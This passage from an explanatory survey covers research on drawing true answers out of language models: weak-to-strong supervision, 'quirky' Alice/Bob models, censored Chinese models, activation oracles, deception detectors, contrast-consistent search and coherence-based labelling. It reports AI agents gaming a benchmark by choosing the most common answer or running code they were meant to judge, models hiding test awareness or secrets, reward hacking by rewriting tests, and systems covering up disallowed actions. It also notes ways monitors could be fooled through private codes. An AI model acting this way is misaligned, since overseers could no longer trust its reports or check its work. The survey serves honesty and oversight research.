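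Later theory supports the same concern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error, and traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and to the training objective, which rewards agreement with the supervisor. It also proves that, under certain assumptions and for some tasks with numerical answers, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. An evaluator could measure this disagreement without knowing the correct answers, but would still need reason to think the assumptions held. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models the process as drawing out features the strong model has already learned, much as Hase and colleagues suggested for easy examples. In this account, imperfect features still limit the student's accuracy.

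### Claude agents take up the problem

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then spent five days and about $18,000 inventing and testing their own methods, the best of which reached 0.97.

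One of the successful methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong. It uses signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model gives the same answer when the order of the two replies is swapped. It then combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's own answer, giving the label less weight where it seems unreliable.

The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and learn the score. The answers therefore guided the search, although they were not used in training. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also reached 0.94 on judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, after the researchers had adjusted its settings but not its design. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics and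 worsened performance on code.

The methods have not yet worked on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues tried the method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4 and found an improvement of half a point, within the margin of error. They had tried only one simple form of question, and suspect it was not a good way to get the larger model's opinion. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

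Some agents scored well without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the supervisor. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers noticed and disqualified these entries. Choosing the most common answer would be hard to detect on questions with unknown answers, because it would look like a successful method until somebody worked out the answers.

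By late 2026, strong models had often done better than their training labels, sometimes by a wide margin, but no method produced this result reliably across tasks. Researchers had also chosen the most successful methods by checking them against correct answers.

### Hard questions that people have answered

All these experiments need an answer key for the hard questions, which people or their tools had to produce. A college physics question is hard for a third-grader and for a small language model, but a physicist has answered it. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific problems. In Christiano's terms, the experiments test generalization among the first three columns, and applying their results to the fourth is a guess.

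The guess is risky because an answer key written by experts can't be used to distinguish an honest student from one that simulates experts. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, either student might score 80% and recover the whole gap. A high PGR rules out only a student that simulates the weak supervisor.

The models' training text may also have included the answers to the test questions. Hase and colleagues could not check whether it contained their questions or close copies of them. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's training text included simple science questions like theirs. Knowledge that a future system works out for itself might be harder to elicit, because none of its training text will state it.

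Burns and colleagues took a first step toward removing this advantage, using image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. They trained a simple classifier on top of one of these models, using labels from an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The new classifier reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it was trained on correct labels, so it closed about 42% of the gap between the older classifier and that higher score. This suggests that weak supervision can draw out knowledge nobody had put into words for the model. But the questions were about what a photograph shows, which people can answer.

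Chess comes closer to what is needed, because some computer programs play better than any person and can grade the moves. But the student would also have to play better than any person, and the GPT-4 models did not. Clymer and colleagues suggest using tasks in which language models already surpass people, such as guessing the next word of a text. The text supplies the correct word, so no person has to be able to guess it. When no source supplies the correct answer, an evaluator cannot measure the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy or the ceiling, and so cannot calculate how much of the gap a method has recovered.

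## Models that know an answer and give another

When a model gets a hard question wrong, it may not have the right answer. No method of questioning could then recover it, so researchers may learn little about a method from its failure. They therefore look for models that have the true answer but give a false one, where the researchers know both. They can then apply a method without giving it the true answers and count how many it recovers.

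### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models, which they call "quirky", by training them to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob does. They prepared 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with a rule for Bob's mistakes. Most of the rules resemble errors a careless person might make.

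| Question | Bob says yes if | Harder questions have |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | the first digit is one too high and the rest is right | larger numbers |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | it is the region's most populous city | smaller cities |
| Did this person write this book? | the author's first name is right | books with fewer reader ratings |
| Is this review positive? | it contains any of 2,000 positive words | reviews that other language models misjudge |

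For example, a quirky model given 347 + 512 = 859 should answer "true" for Alice and "false" for Bob. It should give the opposite answers for 347 + 512 = 959. Mallen and colleagues trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 quirky models.

They then trained probes on the models' activations, using only the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts that named Alice. On these prompts the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe could learn to predict either one. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions, in prompts that named Bob, where the two often differ. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

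The best probes mostly tracked the truth rather than Bob's answers. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of only 0.53 when scored against the truth on his hard questions, which is close to guessing. A probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts reached 0.87 on her hard questions. The best method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When the test changed only the name, the best method recovered 89% of the corresponding gap.

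The best method recovered 92% of the gap on whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, but only 40% on school science. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, for instance, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88.

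An evaluator can apply this rule without knowing any of Bob's correct answers. But the researchers based it on tests with an answer key, in which they and others before them had seen middle layers do better. On a new kind of model, the evaluator would have to assume that this pattern still holds.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that only raises an alarm, like the mechanistic anomaly detection ARC had hoped for. They recorded the scores that probes on every layer gave to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's scores departed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. The detector may have been partly responding to the name itself. On the question about capital cities, Bob's rule is usually right and the models' answers barely changed with the name, yet the same kind of detector scored between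 0.69 and 0.90.

Another reason this finding may not generalize is that the model was trained to give correct answers whenever Alice appeared, as well as to reproduce Bob's mistakes, so it needed some way of computing both. When the researchers trained a probe on correct labels for Bob's prompts, it did almost as well as on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867), which confirms that the correct answers were still recoverable. They might be less accessible in a system that had been rewarded only for false answers on a subject.

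A probe can be useful even if it is not very accurate. Mallen and colleagues point out that it helps if the probe's mistakes differ from those of the model's output and of human judges, because an evaluator can then use disagreements between them to decide where to look.

### Censored topics

Bob's mistakes are artificial, so a method that works on them might fail on falsehoods that arise in ordinary development. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models that were not built as tests. Their developers train them to avoid certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse to answer questions about these subjects or give false answers. Occasionally they answer correctly, which suggests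 that they have the information.

The researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 such subjects and asked Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test. To make the answer key, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, each question 20 times. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three answers and another model judged it correct. For a question about how people in China commemorate the Tiananmen protests, the key includes candles and the image of the man who stood in front of the tanks. The key contains more than 1,500 facts for the 90 questions.

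Three methods worked best. The first gives the model plain text to continue instead of a conversation to answer. The second starts the prompt with truthful answers to unrelated questions. The third trains the model further on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. After this training, a smaller Qwen model revealed 73% of the facts over ten attempts at each question, up from 26%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known them.

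It is less clear that the methods made the models more honest. Examples of ordinary conversation unrelated to truthfulness also helped, as did further training on a general set of instructions. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best methods work by impairing a model's ability to hide information. That is enough for an auditor when the censorship is shallow, but it might not be enough when a system conceals information more robustly.

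The two methods that need no access to a model's internals also worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1. But no method removed every falsehood. One method, having the model write the user's side of the conversation, made both Qwen models less accurate, although it had done well in earlier studies on models that researchers had built to keep secrets.

An evaluator without the answer key would have had trouble choosing between the methods. One method, which writes the start of the model's reply, made the smaller Qwen model reveal more facts but also state more falsehoods, and the evaluator would have seen both as extra detail.

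Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways of catching a false answer after the model had given it. In one test, they showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. But when they asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

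Probes offered a check that used fewer resources. The researchers trained them on 306 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but in one it came after an instruction to be accurate and in the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. On the censored subjects, the probes did about as well as self-assessment for the smaller model and somewhat worse for the larger one.

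These scores leave out answers that were partly right and partly wrong, which are presumably the hardest to classify. The answer key also contains only what two American models agree on. This matters little for events that journalists and historians have documented for decades, but it means that the study, like TruthfulQA, measures agreement with a reference. The study adds good evidence that a model can keep information its developers trained it not to state, and that fairly simple methods can recover much of it.

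### Asking a model about another model's activations

A probe answers one question chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is true. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. An Activation Oracle is a modern version of the reporter in ARC's vault example.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and a program adds the other model's activations to the oracle's own at those positions. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the one to insert, the result is

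h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The scaling gives the inserted activation the same length as the oracle's own, whichever layer it came from.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the other model had received, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

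They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models play a game in which they give hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on a model's internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of this kind scored 52%. The oracles' training had included no activations from models with a trained-in secret, so these results show generalization to a new kind of task.

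A score of 21% also means the oracle was wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses wrongly and that, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty, it usually answers even when it has little evidence. They could identify the wrong guesses because they knew the secret words, but an auditor who didn't know them would see only a confident answer.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating how far to trust such an answer, using four oracles and the same secret-word game. The best method was to list the possible words and have the oracle score each one. This improved accuracy for every oracle and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods. But the auditor's list has to include the secret, so the method can't be used to find out whether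 a system has noticed a danger that nobody has thought of.

Training the oracle raises the same problem as training ARC's reporter, because developers can grade the oracle's answers only for statements whose truth they know. An oracle could get a perfect score by reporting what an informed person would accept.

A simple way for an oracle to do this is what *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The oracle works out from the activations what text the other model was reading, then answers as anyone who had read that text might. In the vault, this would mean reconstructing the video and reporting what a viewer would conclude. Text inversion can't fully explain the oracle's answers in the secret-word game, because the word appears nowhere in the text, but the oracle might still use it on other questions.

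The same paper's researchers also wanted to reduce false answers and answers too vague to be wrong, both of which they attribute partly to poor training data. They built a new set of questions by having a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half whose answers the first half might already determine. The second half serves as the answer key, so no person has to know the answers. But this rewards the oracle for predicting what a model will write, and the most important cases are those in which the model knows an answer and never writes it.

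When an oracle doesn't report a concept, that is also weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and examines oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after fine-tuning.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried a method that does not require known correct answers. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description, and rewarded the pair when the rebuilt activation was close to the original. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers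 confirmed their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

This closely resembles a proposal from ARC's prize competition, and ARC's counterexample still applies. The two models could use the wording of a false description as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), a teacher model first supplies descriptions for both models to learn from, so the ordinary meanings of the words come from the teacher's guesses.

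Developers are using these tools anyway, because the alternatives are getting worse. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

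### What counts as deception

Measuring a deception detector's reliability requires examples in which a model is definitely deceiving someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that researchers don't have such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

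Much deceptive behaviour does not involve planning. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead on instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues put the opossum in the same category as a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, and the quirky models seem to belong there too. A detector that catches such reflexes may miss a system that plans its lies, because the two may have little in common internally.

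Researchers often try to get more elaborate deception by giving the model a role. In one scenario from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count this reply as dishonest, but an actor who says false lines is not lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had probably written prompts like the secret service one, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

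A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. They did not see the same persistence when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement had probably changed the model's belief about its own identity, which would make the false answer honest. This is their most serious point for the study of honesty in general, because no test of honesty works if the researchers are wrong about what the model believes. A test can still include reflexive falsehoods, since these are dishonest if the model's best estimate differs from what it says.

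Researchers can train a belief into a model and then train the model never to reveal it, but if the second step succeeds, they can no longer check by asking whether the model holds the belief. A partial solution is to choose beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, some of the models in the Activation Oracle tests deny knowing the user's gender but give advice suited to a user of a particular gender, which is evidence that they hold a belief about it.

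The censored models partly answer Smith and colleagues' objection (Nanda is an author of both papers). Their falsehoods come from commercial training and involve no role-play, and their occasional correct answers show that they have the information. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that detecting lies may be surprisingly easy, but their evidence covers only one kind of falsehood. The habit weakens after a few unrelated examples, so it looks more like the opossum's reflex than the poker player's bluff, and the study doesn't supply the missing cases of strategic deception.

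Smith and colleagues don't think the difficulties are insurmountable. They recommend more study of agents that act as well as talk, since an agent's actions can contradict its words. Reward hacking is a promising case, because an agent that rewrites a test instead of repairing the program leaves the altered test behind. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports that a clear internal signal accompanies such behaviour and that probes can detect it. Lindsey describes real incidents in which Claude and other systems tried to cover up actions that their developers had disallowed. Investigators can label cases like these from the record of what the agent did, but a false answer to a question that nobody else can answer may leave none.

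## Finding truth without labels

The probes that recovered correct answers from prompts naming Bob were trained on correctly labelled questions. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get true answers from a model without any correct labels. This keeps people's labelling mistakes out of the training, and a developer can apply the same procedure whether or not anyone knows the answers. But the procedure then needs another way to tell truth from falsehood. Researchers have mostly used logic, starting with the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

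### A statement and its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method built on this rule. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that give opposite answers. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A language model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each.

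The activations for the two texts differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers average the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each "Yes" text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation averages 5 over the "Yes" texts and 1 over the "No" texts. Values of 6 for a particular "Yes" text and 0 for its "No" partner then become +1 and −1.

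The researchers then fit a probe that turns the adjusted activations into a probability that the text is true. If p(x⁺) is its output for the "Yes" text and p(x⁻) its output for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is small when at least one probability is close to 0. Here is the loss for several possible outputs on the question about cats.

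| p(x⁺), "Yes" | p(x⁻), "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first row is a good pair. In the second, the probe rates both "Yes" and "No" as probably true, so the loss is high. The next two rows show why the method needs both terms. A probe that always output 0.5 would have perfect consistency, and one that always output 0 would have perfect confidence.

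In the last row the probe is wrong about cats, yet the loss is as low as in the first. So a probe that gets every question backwards does as well in training as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by reading each probe in whichever direction was more accurate on the test questions, which uses correct labels and guarantees a score of at least 50%. They suggest that sentences joined by "and" could settle the direction without labels, since "cats are mammals and cats are not mammals" must be false.

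"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The averages leave out one model because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after adjusting the answers so that half came out each way. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the trained probe. Its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as that of direct questioning.

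Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have copied the mistakes in the prompt while its activations still held the right answers, but the unfamiliar format may also have caused the drop, since a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model. Burns and colleagues did not test lying models because they knew of no suitable experiment at the time.

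### Alice's opinion

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss without tracking truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can do this by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If it does, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text, and if it doesn't, the reverse. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

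The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A simple probe might be unable to count letters from a real model's activations, and even if one could, training might not find it. So Farquhar and colleagues at Google also tested what the method finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting weights.

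Such words don't get into data by accident, but opinions often do. In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, then stated whether she thought the review was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, which was random, rather than whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion on the question but gave examples of her naming the topics of short texts. She named them correctly, except that she always answered wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers about companies while still getting other topics right.

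These prompts strongly emphasize Alice's opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, she had to repeat it several times before the result was as clear. The probes also may not have found anything like a belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the first prompt about Alice contains the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once in her opinion and once in the answer, and the probe may have detected only whether the two words matched. Either way, the probe would not help an evaluator who wants the truth.

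Even ordinary choices of prompt wording affected the probes' accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the probes were more accurate when the prompt said to take each question literally. An evaluator without correct labels has no obvious way to pick the better prompt.

### Why the probe follows whatever stands out

The logical rule seems to contribute surprisingly little to CCS's accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no logic, finds the direction along which a set of measurements varies most. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the activations in each contrast pair, its accuracy averaged 70.1%, only about one point below that of CCS.

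Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each of the two loss terms in turn. On a set of statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with the full method, 98% without the consistency term, and 70% without the confidence term. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. In a well-made set of contrast pairs, truth is often what varies most, so the probe finds it, but if something else varies more, the probe tends to find that instead.

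Researchers call a feature salient when it stands out in this way. Schouten and Bloem argue that it would be better to measure consistency relative to how much the activations vary in a given direction, since a direction with no variation is trivially consistent. Their method is about as accurate as CCS and doesn't depend on random starting weights, but it still needs pairs that differ only in truth.

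### What people would call true

Burns himself was unsure how widely CCS would work. In 2022 he guessed that the language models of the time might contain only a feature for what a person would say is true. A future system with more knowledge than people might contain a second feature, for what is true according to the system itself. Both features would be logically consistent, so CCS could find either one, producing an evaluation simulator if it found the first or an honest reporter if it found the second.

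He was fairly optimistic about separating a model's own view from its prediction of what people would say. He expected a model to keep track of only a few truth-like features, perhaps two to eight, so researchers could list them all and look for differences. On questions too hard for any person to answer, the feature for what people would say should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give a confident yes or no.

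Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be much longer. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions, can help a model predict text from the internet. They also expect that adding more logical rules to the loss wouldn't help much, because a simulated person's beliefs can obey those rules too.

Burns's test would rule out a feature that represents what an ordinary person would say, if that person admits to not knowing. It would not rule out a feature that represents an imagined expert who is confident and wrong, because that feature would also give definite answers to hard questions. Experiments would be needed to find out how many such features a real model contains.

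### Consistent and false

Everest is taller than K2, and K2 is taller than Mont Blanc. A system that gets every such comparison backwards would answer that Mont Blanc is taller than K2, K2 is taller than Everest, and Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. It would also answer no if asked whether Everest is taller than Mont Blanc. These answers are all false, but they are consistent with one another.

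A mistaken person's beliefs can be as consistent with one another as a correct person's. In ARC's vault example, someone fooled by the photograph would say that the diamond is on its pedestal, that nobody has taken it and that the insurers needn't be told. An evaluation simulator that reproduced these answers would pass any test that only compared them with one another.

Inconsistency is much better evidence, because it proves that at least one answer is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this to test systems that people can't grade. The evaluator needs a rule for how the correct answers to related questions must be related. For example, a team can win the World Cup only if it gets through the group stage. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one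 forecast is wrong, although the rule doesn't reveal which.

Checking a system's answers for contradictions only loosely limits its possible error rate. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers to 500 statements and their 500 negations, and contradicts itself on 50 of the pairs. Each of those 50 pairs contains exactly one wrong answer. In each of the other 450 pairs, the two answers are either both right or both wrong. The system has therefore made between 50 and 950 mistakes in 1,000 answers, which is an error rate between 5% and 95%.

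Fluri and colleagues found mistakes in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. When the researchers rotated or reflected 200,000 such positions, the rating moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one actual game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but it put Black's chance at 0% after that move was made.

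A beginner can see that something has gone wrong in these cases without knowing the correct rating of either position. Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut the failures by a factor of three to seven, so the stronger player was also more consistent. But an automated search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling, which suggests that a low failure rate on ordinary positions can be misleading.

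The same approach works for questions about the future or the law. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast sporting records in successive years and found that it sometimes predicted a later record that was worse than an earlier one, which can't happen. GPT-3.5 sometimes became more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added a crime to the suspect's history.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists further rules of this kind. One is that the probabilities of two events must add up to the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both do. If a forecaster gives rain 60%, wind 50%, at least one of them 80% and both 40%, the first two add up to 110% and the last two to 120%, so the forecasts can't all be right. Changing any one of the four by 10 percentage points could remove the conflict, so the check doesn't show which forecasts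 are wrong.

A simpler check is to ask the same question many times. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) describes two established ways to use the results, which are to take the most common answer and to flag claims that change between attempts. Repetition can expose an answer that the model is making up, but not a misconception that it repeats every time.

### Letting a model label its own examples

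Logical rules alone leave too many possibilities open, so later methods also use what the model has learned from its training text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper uses a model trained only to predict text.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements:

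1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Logic requires that one of the first two is true and the other false, and likewise for the last two. That leaves four possible sets of labels. To compare them, the algorithm shows the model three of the statements with their labels and asks how probable the remaining label is. It repeats this for each statement and adds up the logarithms of the four probabilities. The score is

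U = α × (sum of the log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

where α is a number that the researchers set, usually starting at 50.

Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when statements 2 and 4 are labeled true. The score is then 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If 1 and 3 are labeled true, the labels still follow a single idea, but an odd one, and the model might give each label 0.6, for a score of about −102. If 1 and 4 are labeled true, the labels follow no obvious idea, and the model might give each label 0.3, for a score of about −241. The algorithm ranks the first set highest because its score is closest to zero.

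With thousands of statements, nobody can try every combination, so the algorithm builds up the labels gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one that it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the combinations that logic allows and keeps the one with the best score.
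4. It accepts the change if the total score has gone up. If the score has gone down, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, and does so less and less often as the search goes on.

The last step helps the search escape from a poor start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the beginning and about a 2% chance after a thousand rounds. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

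The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced, or put them in its prompt as examples. The table compares the results with those from human-supplied labels and from CCS.

| Task | ICM | Labels from people | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63% |
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53% |
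| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

In the third row, the labels came from one person per example, while the test used the majority view of four people. In the other rows, the labels were the benchmark's own correct answers. The blog post task is the most relevant to questions whose answers the evaluator doesn't know, because people are bad at guessing a blogger's gender from their posts. Five people who tried were right only 60% of the time, but the researchers could check the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender.

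Wen and colleagues also trained two chatbots based on Claude Sonnet 4, one using a reward model trained on ICM's labels and the other using a reward model trained on Anthropic's own human labels. A separate reward model gave the two chatbots about the same average score, but the ICM version did better on conversation and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

ICM did no better than chance when the researchers chose a rule that the model had no reason to guess. They made pairs of poems, decided that the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked only which poem was better. ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the question.

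*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Many rules can fit a learner's examples, so the learner needs some preference among them. ICM in effect prefers the set of answers that the original model finds most probable as a whole. The paper argues that no other available preference has a better worst-case guarantee, because the original model is the best available approximation of the process that produced the data. This guarantee is reassuring when that process mostly produces true statements. But if people have mostly written down a misconception, the most probable set of answers may well be the misconception and everything that follows from it.

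### Simpler methods and a leak

Wen and colleagues at first thought their results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiments with the labels deleted from the files. A follow-up, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), gives other reasons for caution. It found that methods needing much less compute came close to ICM on the same tasks. For judging which reply is more helpful, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example worked almost as well as one with correctly labelled examples, because the examples helped mainly by showing the model the format.

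For the mathematics problems, the model needed something closer to real labels. The researchers used bootstrapping, in which they collected the model's answers to some questions, put them in the prompt as examples, and asked again. Two rounds recovered much of the benefit of correct examples.

They also found that the correct labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA result. The logical rule had to specify which answers to a question could be true together, and the researchers had derived it from those labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. Several of the listed answers name different cities and are all false, so the rule required them to have the same label. If the model recognised one as false, the rule supplied the right label for the rest. An evaluator who didn't know the answers could not have written that rule.

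Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on the task of comparing replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. Stopping at the peak would have required the correct labels, as it did for students that learned from weak supervisors.

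More data did not help the low-compute unsupervised methods either. With over ten times as many correctly labelled examples, they mostly performed about the same or fell to near-chance accuracy, while ordinary training improved by about 10 percentage points. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect these methods to draw out knowledge that people lack, because the methods could fail wherever a false human belief is both consistent and salient.

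### Three harder tests

Most of the same researchers then built data sets in which truth stands out less. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and easy-to-hard probes, which they trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text.

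#### Something more noticeable than truth

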